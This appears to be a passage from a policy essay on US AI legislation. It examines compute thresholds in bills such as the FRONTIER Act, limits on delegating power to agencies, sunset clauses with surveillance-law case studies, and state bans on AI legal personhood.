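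- A large frontier developer had revenue above $50 million over the past three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- A very large frontier developer had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the Under Secretary to set thresholds at the level "best calculated" to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest. The Under Secretary would have to consider better algorithms and hardware, changes in the cost of training, inflation and the effect on companies. At least every two years, the office would have to review the thresholds, decide whether an increase is warranted and publish its reasons.

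These instructions do not fit a power that can only raise the threshold. Better algorithms, for example, are a reason to lower it. If the Under Secretary found that models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could help someone make a biological weapon, the office could publish that finding but could not bring the models into the tier. The bill also delays any change for at least 180 days. That would give companies useful warning of a lower threshold, but an increase can only relieve them of duties, so the delay just keeps them in the tier for at least six more months.

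Legislators may reasonably want to decide for themselves whether to lower the threshold, since doing so would expose new companies to fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The restriction also assures smaller developers that no official will extend the law to them. But it gives the Under Secretary no way to deal with models like the Claude releases that, according to Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, advanced the frontier in 2026 with less than 10^26 operations.

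The states could not easily fill the gap either, because the bill bars them from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of this ban. The bill also gives the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power to suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. That power covers only frontier models, so each increase in the threshold would exclude some models from it.

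In its Advanced AI Framework of June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a lower threshold, covering companies that develop models using more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An agency would review these criteria at least once a year. The framework suggests that the agency could also make rules to keep guidance current, with safeguards against too much discretion, but it does not settle whether the agency could change the criteria. Anthropic expects that a capability threshold might eventually make more sense, because the computation needed for a dangerous model may fall.

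| Proposal | Where coverage begins | Who could move the line | A leading company's model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | 10^26, plus $50 million in yearly revenue | Congress, with yearly advice | Outside |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26, with higher tiers based on revenue and spending | The Under Secretary, upward only; otherwise Congress | Outside, and no official could bring it in |
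| Anthropic's framework | 10^25, plus AI revenue or research spending | Left open, with a yearly agency review | Covered |

None of these has become law. H.R. 9925 will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends on January 3, 2027. Semafor reported in September that the only bill with a chance of passing before then was a separate Senate bill that Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were still drafting.

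### The dispute over 10^25

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the draft translated the framework into legislative language, in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

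David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, criticized the bill's compute threshold the next day. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports him saying that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he added on November 30 that 10^25 FLOPs was about a hundredth of the leading models' compute and that the costs could give well-funded laboratories an edge over smaller rivals.

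Sacks is right that the compute figure would soon exclude very few serious developers. At $2 per chip-hour, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million, less than 3 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue. But the framework's criteria would not cover a company just for training such a model. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a $100 million research budget would remain exempt however much computation it used.

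The money test would therefore mostly determine which companies are covered, and whether Sacks's prediction comes true depends on how many eventually meet it. That number could grow quickly if AI revenue does. It would also depend heavily on what counts as "AI-derived" revenue. For a company that sells accounting software with an AI assistant, that might be all of its revenue or almost none, depending on who counts it.

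A lower threshold would also bind Anthropic. According to McCandlish, most of the company's 2026 models would fall outside a law with a 10^26 threshold, whereas its proposal would cover any of them above 10^25. This makes it less likely that the company chose its number to spare itself. But it does not fully answer Sacks, because a company of Anthropic's size can afford evaluators and lawyers much more easily than one that has just reached $500 million in revenue.

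Sacks's comparison with the leading models also depends on computation being a good guide to which models are near the frontier. If some of the best models of 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, they were within a factor of ten of Anthropic's line.

Safety advocates disliked the bill for other reasons. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Outside evaluators would not need a licence, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. To stop a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to the department's judgment. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve either more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, according to Stanciuc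 (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

Hashim objects that the bill would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Because the bill would also override the state laws, only Congress could make the rules stricter. A lower compute threshold would cover more companies, but that has limited value if the duties become outdated. The FRONTIER Act has nearly the opposite weakness, because its Under Secretary could update the safety requirements every year but could only shrink the group of companies that must meet them.

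Cimino called the part of the bill that overrides state law "not precise enough" and said that Anthropic would rewrite it. Mowshowitz thought this missed the main problem, which was that a company known for its concern about safety had opened negotiations with such a weak text.

### A definition based on capability

The Center for Data Innovation, an affiliate of the think tank ITIF, wants laws to stop relying on a compute threshold because it expects one to cover too many harmless models and miss some capable ones. It proposes that Congress direct CAISI to consult industry, write a definition based on the capabilities these laws are meant to address, and update it regularly.

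This would tie the legal test more closely to the danger. For example, a law could cover any model that gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon, whether its developer used 10^24 or 10^27 operations. But developers would not know for certain whether the law covered them until they had trained and tested the model, as with the performance test in the first draft of SB 1047. CAISI could reduce this problem by keeping a compute figure as an early warning and using capability tests for the final decision. LawAI recommended a similar combination in comments to California's expert group, with compute as the first filter and capability evaluations as a complement.

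The proposal does not specify what legal force CAISI's definition would have. If Congress had to vote on each version, the definition would be advice, as in California. If a new version automatically changed which companies had duties, Congress would be giving an agency part of its power to make law, and the Constitution limits how Congress can do that.

At least one bill already includes this kind of delegation. The US House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* would require a cabinet secretary to set "capability or other thresholds" that identify the models and developers that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. The bill itself sets no numerical threshold for the models it would cover.

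### How much Congress can delegate

The Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, but the Supreme Court lets Congress leave decisions to officials if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide them. The phrase comes from *J. W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928), which also concerned changing a number in a statute. Congress had allowed the President to raise or lower import duties by up to half to match the difference between American and foreign production costs. President Coolidge raised the duty on barium dioxide, a chemical, from four cents a pound to six. The Court upheld the increase because Congress had decided the policy and the President had only calculated the figure needed to carry it out.

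This test is easy to pass. The Court has struck down laws for lacking such a principle only twice, both times in 1935. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), it let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set national limits on air pollution with little more guidance than that the limits should be "requisite to protect the public health".

Opponents of delegation hoped for a stricter test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission collects money from telephone companies to pay for service in poor and rural areas, schools and libraries. The challengers argued that Congress should at least have capped the amount. The Court disagreed by six votes to three. The statute required the commission to collect what was "sufficient" for purposes that Congress had described, so it could not collect much less or much more. Congress had made clear both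 the policy and the limits of the commission's power, and it did not have to set a numerical cap.

The FRONTIER Act would almost certainly meet this test. It states the threshold's purpose, lists what the Under Secretary should consider and allows changes in only one direction. The incident-reporting bill gives much more discretion, since "significant risks" to public safety could describe many models, but it is not obviously vaguer than the pollution law. It would be at greater risk than the FRONTIER Act if the Court adopted a stricter test. In the 2025 case, Justice Gorsuch, in a dissent joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, would have required Congress to decide more itself.

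The same decision supports letting CAISI consult industry. A private company calculates how much money the telephone fund needs, and the challengers argued that this gave the company public power. The Court found no violation because the commission supervises the company and makes the final decision. AI companies could likewise advise CAISI on a definition, as long as an official was responsible for adopting it.

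### Why the power has to be explicit

A law can satisfy the intelligible-principle test and still not give an agency the power it wants to use, as *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014) shows. The Clean Air Act required permits for sources that emitted more than 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year. Those thresholds were reasonable for ordinary pollutants but far too low for carbon dioxide, which even large apartment buildings emit in such quantities. The EPA calculated that applying them to greenhouse gases would raise applications for one kind of permit from about 800 a year to nearly 82,000. To avoid this, it raised the threshold for greenhouse gases to as much as 100,000 tons.

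The Supreme Court held that the agency could not do that, even though the agency was probably right that the numbers in the statute no longer made sense. The numbers were unambiguous, and an agency may not rewrite unambiguous numbers because they have become inconvenient.

Under the Great American AI Act draft, an attempt to change the 10^26 threshold by regulation would very likely fail for the same reason. The Secretary of Commerce could issue rules "necessary to carry out" the transparency section, but carrying out that section means applying the threshold it sets. The draft also has a different procedure for changing the definition, a report to Congress.

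The major questions doctrine makes general language even riskier. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court said that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to make decisions of vast economic and political significance. Deciding which AI companies need outside audits and whose models the government can suspend could well be such a decision. The FRONTIER Act names the threshold and expressly lets the Under Secretary increase it, so an increase from 10^26 to 2 × 10^26 would be safe under the doctrine.

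A court might not uphold a very large change to the threshold. In *MCI v. AT&T* (1994), the Supreme Court ruled that a power to "modify" certain requirements allowed moderate changes but not the removal of the central one. Raising the threshold to 10^30 would leave the law with no models to cover, so a court could strike it down on that ground. The increase would also contradict the instruction to cover models that present catastrophic risk.

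Under *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts decide for themselves what an ambiguous federal statute means. For the previous 40 years, they had accepted an agency's reasonable reading. The Court said Congress can still give an agency discretion, for example by expressly letting it define a term. Judges then check only that the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned properly.

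Courts could therefore treat the number in a compute threshold quite differently from the method of counting. Congress would have expressly delegated the choice of number to the Under Secretary, so a court would mainly ask whether that choice was reasonable. But the FRONTIER Act gives no similar power to decide whether the computation used to generate artificial training text counts toward the total. If the Under Secretary issued guidance saying that it counts, as the European Commission has, a company could ask a court to interpret the definition for itself. The answer could determine whether the law covers some distilled models.

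### The evidence for a new number

Even if a statute clearly authorizes a threshold, a court can strike it down if the agency does not explain it. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts set aside arbitrary agency decisions. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected the government's decision to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts, because officials had not considered obvious alternatives or connected their decision to the evidence.

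Officials based the supercomputer limits largely on what was coming to market. Those limits might not have survived this kind of review, but Congress had exempted export controls from most of it. An AI threshold under the FRONTIER Act would not have that exemption, and an Under Secretary who justified 10^27 only by saying that it matched the latest models would be vulnerable to challenge. The statutory test is which models present catastrophic risk, so the agency would need evidence about what models between the old and new thresholds can do.

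However, somebody has to bring the case. A company brought into the tier by a lower threshold has an obvious injury and can sue. When the threshold rises, the companies that leave the tier have no reason to sue, and members of the public who worry about a future disaster may struggle to show the concrete personal harm that federal courts require. The FRONTIER Act permits only increases, so the Under Secretary's weakest decisions could be the least likely to reach a judge.

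### Why Congress cannot keep a veto

European legislators keep some control over the 10^25 threshold because either Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act. Congress cannot copy this arrangement. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a provision that let either house overrule the Attorney General's decision to allow a person facing deportation to stay, as the House had done to Jagdish Chadha. The Court held that the House was changing Chadha's legal rights, which Congress can do only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the President. A clause allowing the Senate alone to reject a new compute threshold would be invalid for the same reason.

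Congress can also oversee changes to a threshold by requiring a report and a waiting period, as it did for supercomputers, or by making a new threshold depend on its approval. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an earlier evaluation bill under which a new definition would take effect only after a joint resolution. This requirement is constitutional because a joint resolution passes both houses and goes to the President, but meeting it is hardly easier than amending the law.

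The Congressional Review Act of 1996 already gives Congress a faster way to reject new regulations, by a joint resolution that senators cannot filibuster. But the President can veto the resolution, and will usually support a rule that the administration has just issued. The procedure therefore has a realistic chance of succeeding mainly when a new president takes office soon after the rule is issued. In the EU, by contrast, the Commission cannot override an objection from Parliament.

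### What the statute has to say

For an agency's new threshold to survive in court, the statute should do the following:

- Name the official and the exact figure that the official may change. The FRONTIER Act needs some repair here. Its text misprints the threshold as "10✖26", which would be 260 operations, and refers to definitions by letter although they have numbers.
- Say whether the figure may go up, down or both ways. If Congress also wants the agency to replace computation with capability tests, or to decide what counts toward the total, it has to say that separately.
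- State the purpose of the tier in terms that a court can apply, and list the evidence the agency must weigh. "Models that present catastrophic risk" is adequate if the statute defines that risk, as the FRONTIER Act does.
- Limit the size of each change, for example to a factor of ten every two years. Under *Consumers' Research* this is probably unnecessary, but it would help if the Court adopted a stricter test, and it would make it harder to argue that the agency had rewritten the law.
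- Require public comment, published reasons and advance notice, and apply a lower threshold only to duties that arise after it takes effect.
- Leave out any veto by one house or a committee.

Congress could add all of this to the FRONTIER Act in a page or two, but it would also have to fund the work. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that the bill gives the Under Secretary's office no appropriation or hiring authority and very little power to charge fees. An office without staff to test models would find it hard to assemble the evidence a court expects. The federal threshold would then stay at 10^26, and if the bill had overridden the state laws, no state threshold would remain to fall back on.

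## Laws written to expire

A legal threshold can stay in place for years because an agency lacks the money or staff to change it, or because a legislature doesn't act. A law with a sunset clause ends on a set date unless legislators vote to renew it, so they can't keep its threshold by doing nothing. Congress has used such clauses in surveillance law since 2001, and two senators have proposed one for a federal program to test AI models.

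### What happens when nobody votes

Suppose a statute sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. The Senate wants to lower it to 10^25, and the House does not. The table gives invented values for how much the Senate and three possible versions of the House like each outcome.

| Chamber | 10^25 | 10^26 | No law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| House that badly wants a law | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| House that could manage without one | 3 | 8 | 5 |
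| House that would rather have none | 3 | 8 | 9 |

If the law has no expiry date, the threshold stays at 10^26 in all three cases, because the House blocks any cut and the Senate blocks any repeal.

If the law is about to expire, the result depends on which version of the House the Senate faces. The first would accept even 10^25 rather than have no law, so the Senate has a real chance of getting that threshold. The second would rather let the law lapse than accept 10^25, so the Senate has to settle for 10^26. With the third, the law lapses, even though the Senate would have blocked a repeal. A sunset clause therefore helps whichever side minds a lapse less, even if that side has the worse argument about where the threshold belongs.

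Gersen (2007) examined how temporary laws redistribute power in *Temporary Legislation*. Legislators who pass a temporary law leave more of the decision to their successors. They also gain some control over the executive, because officials whose authority is about to expire have to justify renewing it. Gersen thought the case for temporary laws was strongest when a risk is newly recognized, because legislators can act on what little they know and decide again once they have seen the law at work.

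Ranchordás (2015) makes a similar argument about innovative products whose effects regulators cannot predict. Regulators could adopt temporary rules and review them systematically, or use a "sunrise clause", which announces the rules early but delays their start so that companies can adapt. Experimental legislation goes further by testing a rule for a limited time, often in one region or on one group. For example, legislators could require developers that train models with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP to submit reports for two years, and then check whether any of those models had dangerous abilities.

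Kysar (2011), in *Lasting legislation*, argues that sunset clauses tend not to give legislators better information or more flexibility, and that they damage the political process. Every expiry date gives interest groups another occasion to lobby and politicians another occasion to ask them for support.

Empirical evidence on the question is thin, as *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2017) noted. A later study of American states by Jones and Quandt, summarized in the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, found benefits where expiry was a real possibility and renewal required an active decision. Sunsets on whole agencies produced the most consistent gains, though the gains varied widely between states. Expiry dates became symbolic without a credible threat of expiry and a serious review.

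### The Patriot Act provisions

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and set some of its new surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. In *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*, Liu (2021) traces three of the most disputed powers. One allowed "roving" wiretaps, which follow a suspect who changes phones. Another, section 215, let the government demand any records relevant to an investigation. Congress added the third in 2004 to let the government watch a foreign terrorism suspect without linking that person to any group.

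The first long renewal, in 2006, improved the law by requiring the government to show reasonable grounds for thinking the records were relevant and by letting recipients challenge a demand in court. But four extensions between December 2009 and May 2011 changed only the dates. The Justice Department acknowledged in September 2009 that it had never used the power over unaffiliated suspects, yet Congress renewed that power six more times.

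Those votes also failed to reveal that the National Security Agency had been using section 215 since 2006 to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The public found out in 2013 only because Edward Snowden leaked documents. When the three powers next came up for renewal, in 2015, they lapsed for a day before Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended bulk collection by requiring each demand to name a specific person, account or device. The deadline mattered because defenders of the program could not keep it just by blocking a bill, but the information that the review was supposed to produce had come from a leak.

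The powers lapsed again on March 15, 2020. Four days earlier, the House had passed a bill to renew them and end what remained of the phone-records program, which the agency was reportedly thinking of closing anyway. The Senate passed a different version in May, and the two chambers never agreed on a text.

When Section 215 expired, the law reverted to an older provision that covers only four kinds of business, including car rental and storage companies. The newer powers survive only for investigations that began, or possible crimes that took place, before the expiry date. An AI threshold could revert in the same way. If Congress lowered it from 10^26 to 10^25 for five years and then deadlocked, 10^26 would return, even though five years of better algorithms would have made it a worse threshold than when Congress replaced it.

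### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a court order for each target. The collection also included messages from Americans in touch with those foreigners, and critics want the government to get a warrant before searching for those messages. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) counts four renewals up to 2024, and Congress added two short extensions in 2026.

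| Passed | New expiry date | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2012 | End of 2017 | Only the date |
| January 2018 | End of 2023 | New rules for searching the data. The government had to notify Congress and wait 30 days before it again collected messages that merely mention a target |
| December 2023 | April 19, 2024 | Only the date |
| April 2024 | April 20, 2026 | FBI staff needed approval to search for an American. Congress banned the collection of messages that merely mention a target, but widened the range of companies that had to help |
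| April 2026 | April 30, 2026 | Only the date |
| April 30, 2026 | June 12, 2026 | Only the date |

Only two of the six votes changed how the program worked, but those renewals were the main times Congress revised section 702, so a permanent law might have changed less. The changes did not always go in one direction, as the 2024 act restricted searches but expanded collection.

That act also came close to what Gersen recommends. It lasted two years, the shortest term of any full renewal until then. It also required the Justice Department's inspector general to report on the FBI's searches within 545 days, about six months before the expiry date. Even so, CyberScoop quoted one participant in the April 2026 debate who did not think anyone knew what good the changes had done.

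The House passed a three-year renewal of Section 702 on April 29 by 235 votes to 191, according to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026), but the Senate did not take it up. President Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing finance official and loyal supporter, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily. Democratic support for renewal collapsed, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). A procedural vote failed in the Senate on June 5, a short extension failed in the House on June 11, and Section 702 expired the next day. The deadline forced Congress to vote, but the decisive votes were partly about who should run the agencies.

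The program can continue until March 17, 2027, despite the lapse in the law. In March, a court had approved another year of collection, and the law keeps existing orders in force until they run out. Companies still have to cooperate. When an earlier surveillance law expired in 2008, the court held that it could still enforce the instructions issued under that law.

After March, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target. But the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) reports that two Republican committee chairs urged the administration in June to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. If the President issued one, the expiry would have given the executive more freedom to write its own rules, the opposite of what Gersen expected.

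Congress had still not renewed the law by November 20. Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026) reported that supporters wanted to attach the renewal to the yearly defense bill before the new Congress arrived. Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) announced a letter from 27 groups opposing this plan. The groups expected to have more leverage to win a warrant requirement in the next Congress. Critics of sunsets describe this kind of recurring lobbying, though here civil liberties groups lobbied as well as the government.

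### Seven years for an AI testing program

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025). It would set up a program in the Department of Energy to test any AI system trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Developers would have to take part and, if asked, hand over material such as code, training data and weights. A company that released a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

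Under the evaluation bill mentioned earlier, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the systems covered, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution. The bill gives the resolution no fast track, so senators could filibuster it.

The program would end seven years after the bill became law, unless Congress renewed it. The definition has no expiry date of its own, but it would have little effect once the program ended, because developers' duty is to take part in the program.

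Seven years is very long for a compute threshold. At the central estimate for 2012–2023, algorithms become about 1,350 times more efficient in that time, so an ability that took 10^26 operations when the law passed would take about 7.4 × 10^22 when it expired. That is below the level the EU's guidelines treat as a sign that a model is general-purpose. In the earlier invented example of a number that ages fast, resetting the number every seven years instead of every two would raise the total cost from 8.2 to about 15.3 million dollars a year, almost all of it from errors. The three-year limit in the June draft of the Great American AI Act would return the matter to Congress much sooner.

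The bill is better at producing evidence. Within 360 days the Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight, based on the test results, and then update it every year. The plan would have to propose ways to keep the rules current as algorithms become more efficient. Legislators would therefore have about six years of reports before they had to decide on renewal. But, as in California, the evidence would mostly exclude models below the threshold.

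*After the sunset* argues that a temporary law can influence behavior even after it expires, including behavior that never depended on enforcement. A company that had hired a testing team to work with the department might well keep the team after the program ends.

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day the senators introduced it, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no action since then. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse if Congress does not pass it by January 3.

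### Colorado's delayed start

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 had no expiry date, but the legislature replaced it before it applied. It covered "high-risk" systems, which it defined by use rather than computation. A system was high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision about matters such as a person's job, loan, housing or medical care. Developers and the companies using these systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and the companies using them also had to assess each system's impact.

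Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before its planned start on February 1, 2026. A bill to amend it failed in May 2025. Negotiations over a rewrite collapsed again in a special session that August, and legislators only moved the start date to June 30, 2026. In the spring of 2026 they passed SB 26-189, which replaced the act and starts on January 1, 2027.

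The delay thus served as an unplanned review. Unlike a law with a sunset clause, which lapses if legislators do nothing, the act would have come into force. Companies that disliked it needed legislators to pass a new law, while its supporters could refuse a bad offer and wait. This may help explain why Colorado ended up with a lighter law instead of none.

SB 26-189 drops the "high-risk" category and applies to automated decision-making technology that materially influences a consequential decision. The kinds of decision that count are largely the same as before, so a bank that uses software to help refuse a loan is still likely to be covered. The duties changed more, leaving companies with less to do. The new law no longer imposes the general duty of care or the impact assessments. It mainly requires companies to tell people they are using such technology, explain unfavorable decisions,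 and let people correct their data or ask for human review.

In this review, legislators could not draw on experience with the law, as they could at the end of a temporary one. No company had yet had to carry out an impact assessment under the old act, so legislators could not know how much the assessments would cost or how much discrimination they would uncover. They had to rely on predictions, many of them from companies that wanted lighter duties. A sunrise clause gives companies time to prepare, as Ranchordás intends, but also time to get the law changed.

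### What a forced vote can do for an old number

If Congress had attached a three-year sunset to a 10^26 threshold in 2023, defenders of that number would have had to argue for it again in 2026, when some leading models were being trained with less compute. But the vote would not have shown whether 5 × 10^25 or 10^25 was better. To judge that, legislators need someone to test models on both sides of the line before the deadline, and a sunset clause alone does not provide for those tests. The EU's reviews and California's yearly advice can supply evidence, but they do not force a vote.

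Legislators under pressure can also renew the old threshold for a few months at a time, as they did with surveillance powers. Or they can fail to agree, and the safety duties then expire along with the threshold, even if almost everyone wanted to keep the duties.

Legislators could lower that risk by letting only the number expire. The duties would continue under a general test, such as whether a model is among the most capable of its time, until legislators chose a new number. Large developers would dislike that uncertainty and would have a reason to press for a new number instead of waiting for the law to expire. But smaller companies would face the same uncertainty until the legislature agreed on a number.

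## Legal personhood for AI: flat bans, registers and movable tiers

The thresholds in the earlier cases decide which companies have duties. A law could also make an AI system a legal person, able to own money, sign contracts, sue and be sued. Corporations, ships and cities are already legal persons. According to *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026), no court or country has given AI this status, except perhaps Saudi Arabia, which said in 2017 that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen, probably as a publicity stunt.

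Liebman describes two theories of legal personhood. In the orthodox theory, a legal person is anything that has legal rights or duties. In the bundle theory, personhood is a cluster of separate powers and protections, and an entity could have some without the others. Tiers of AI status would suit the bundle theory. For example, a system in a low tier might be able to pay for its own computing, while one in a higher tier could also sue. Several American states have instead ruled out personhood for every AI system, whatever it can do.

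### Bans that ignore capability

Idaho acted first with Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2022), under which artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements" "shall not be granted personhood". AI was not the main target. The sponsor, Tammy Nichols, said the farming industry had brought her the issue because it feared rights for animals. Her first draft denied personhood to "animals", which include humans, and to inanimate objects, which arguably include corporations. She corrected both mistakes within a week.

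Utah's 2024 ban is more thorough. Under Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), a governmental entity "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI and ten other categories, including weather. "Governmental entity" covers courts, agencies, local governments and the state legislature. The animal rights group Nonhuman Rights Project (2025) argued in court that legislators could not "forever bar" judges and future legislators from recognizing new legal persons. A trial judge dismissed the case in May 2025, ruling that it was not a dispute the court could decide.

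A later legislature can repeal an ordinary statute by majority vote, so "forever" is too strong. Until one does, Utah's judges cannot develop the law case by case, which Liebman considers a loss. Judges often tell people who seek rights for animals to ask legislators instead, but in Idaho and Utah the bills' sponsors relied on false or distorted examples, such as a planned robot brothel in Texas whose machines were supposedly about to get workers' rights.

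The Ohio General Assembly's bill, *H. B. No. 469*, focuses on AI and declares all AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" under state law. It applies regardless of labels such as "artificial superintelligence", so it would still cover more capable future systems. The sponsor wants to stop people from blaming an AI system for harm they caused with it, according to Ohio Capital Journal's *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood* (2025). The Missouri House of Representatives' *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* has very similar wording.

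| State | Main provision on AI | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Nobody may grant it personhood | In force since July 2022 |
| North Dakota | None; legislators replaced a proposed ban with a general definition of "person" | Enacted in 2023 |
| Utah | Government bodies may not grant or recognize its personhood | In force since May 2024 |
| Tennessee | "Person" in the state code excludes it | Enacted in April 2026 |
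| Oklahoma | It is not a person and cannot hold legal rights | Passed the House in March 2026, then stalled in the Senate |
| Ohio | It is nonsentient and cannot be a person | In a House committee as of July 2026 |

The sponsor of Oklahoma's bill may try again, according to High Plains Public Radio's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). Ohio's bill will lapse unless legislators pass it by the end of December.

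A ban on AI personhood may also be easy to get around. If an AI system makes every decision for a corporation, the corporation is still a legal person and can own property and sign contracts as the system directs. To prevent this, Ohio's bill would void any appointment of an AI system as a director, officer or manager, but a human director could still approve whatever the system recommends.

### Reviewing a ban

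None of the bans has an expiry date or a required review. Tony Rost argues in *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that legislators have written laws as if the answer were certain, while the science is unsettled. In a survey he cites, AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 percent that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade. Rost suggests that a ban should expire after ten years unless legislators renew it. He says that, at a minimum, they should have to review it if a body such as the National Academies reports that scientific understanding has materially changed.

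An expiry date carries much less risk in a personhood ban than in a safety law, because no protection would end with it. If Utah's ban lapsed, no AI system would become a legal person, since none was one before the ban. Judges would only regain the power to consider the question. Supporters of the ban might object that they wanted to prevent exactly this, but they could argue for renewal every ten years.

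A review triggered by scientific findings would help only with the ethical case for personhood, which depends on whether a system can suffer or have experiences. The practical case is that legal standing would let victims claim money from the system. A legislature could find this argument persuasive even if it were certain that the system felt nothing.

Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 covers vertebrates, cephalopods such as octopuses, and decapods such as crabs, and lets a minister add other invertebrates by regulation. It was probably easier to give a minister this power because the act gives animals no legal standing. The act also created an expert committee, which reports on whether the government has considered animals' welfare when making policy. Rost presents the law as a model, but mistakenly says it created the committee instead of legislating which species qualify.

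### Europe's electronic persons

The European Parliament considered a movable tier before any American state banned one. Its *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) asked the Commission to propose legislation that would define "smart autonomous robots" and put advanced ones on an EU register. It also asked the Commission to study the long-term option of making at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" responsible for paying for the damage they caused.

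The Commission would have written the criteria for which robots had to register, according to the summary on Parltrack, a site that follows the Parliament's work. A new EU agency might have run the register. Parliament said in general terms that a smart robot had to be autonomous, adapt its behavior to its surroundings and have at least a minor physical body, but it gave no test for "most sophisticated". The body requirement would have excluded an AI agent that trades from rented servers, so the Commission would soon have had to revise the definition or leave out many of the systems most likely to sign contracts.

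In April 2018, more than 150 experts in AI, law and other fields opposed electronic personhood in an open letter to the Commission. They thought Parliament had overestimated what robots could do. They argued that no existing legal status would fit, because the status of natural persons would give robots human rights, and companies and trusts depend on humans to run them. Critics also feared that manufacturers would use electronic persons to avoid paying for the harm their products caused.

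That fear is the strongest part of the case, because a manufacturer could give a robot its own legal standing and very little money. Parliament had suggested a partial remedy in which each robot would have a registration number linked to a compensation fund, so that anyone dealing with the robot could look up how much the fund would pay. This would help a business that can check the register before signing a contract, but not a pedestrian the robot runs over.

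Parliament changed its position in October 2020. In a resolution on civil liability, it said that AI systems did not need legal personality, because the harm they cause nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. A resolution on intellectual property adopted the same day also rejected personality for AI. Parliament did propose a movable tier for the people who operate AI systems. Operators of high-risk systems would have to pay for harm even if they were not at fault, and the Commission would review the list of such systems at least every six months and amend it by delegated act.

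### A private registry

Karnow (1996), in *Liability for Distributed AI*, proposed that something like an insurer grade AI systems. Karnow expected networks of programs to cause damage that nobody could trace to one program or one careless person. The developer of a travel-booking agent, for example, would submit it to a "Turing Registry". The registry would examine how many decisions the agent could make on its own, how well it followed remote instructions and whether it was likely to act outside the travel business. Developers would pay a higher premium for more intelligent agents, because Karnow assumed that greater intelligence meant greater risk.

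Airlines and hotels would admit only certified agents to their computers. If an airline's database were scrambled and one of these agents had been involved, the registry would pay, regardless of who was at fault. The agent would not need to be a legal person. People outside the system, such as neighbors who lost power because an agent diverted electricity, might get nothing.

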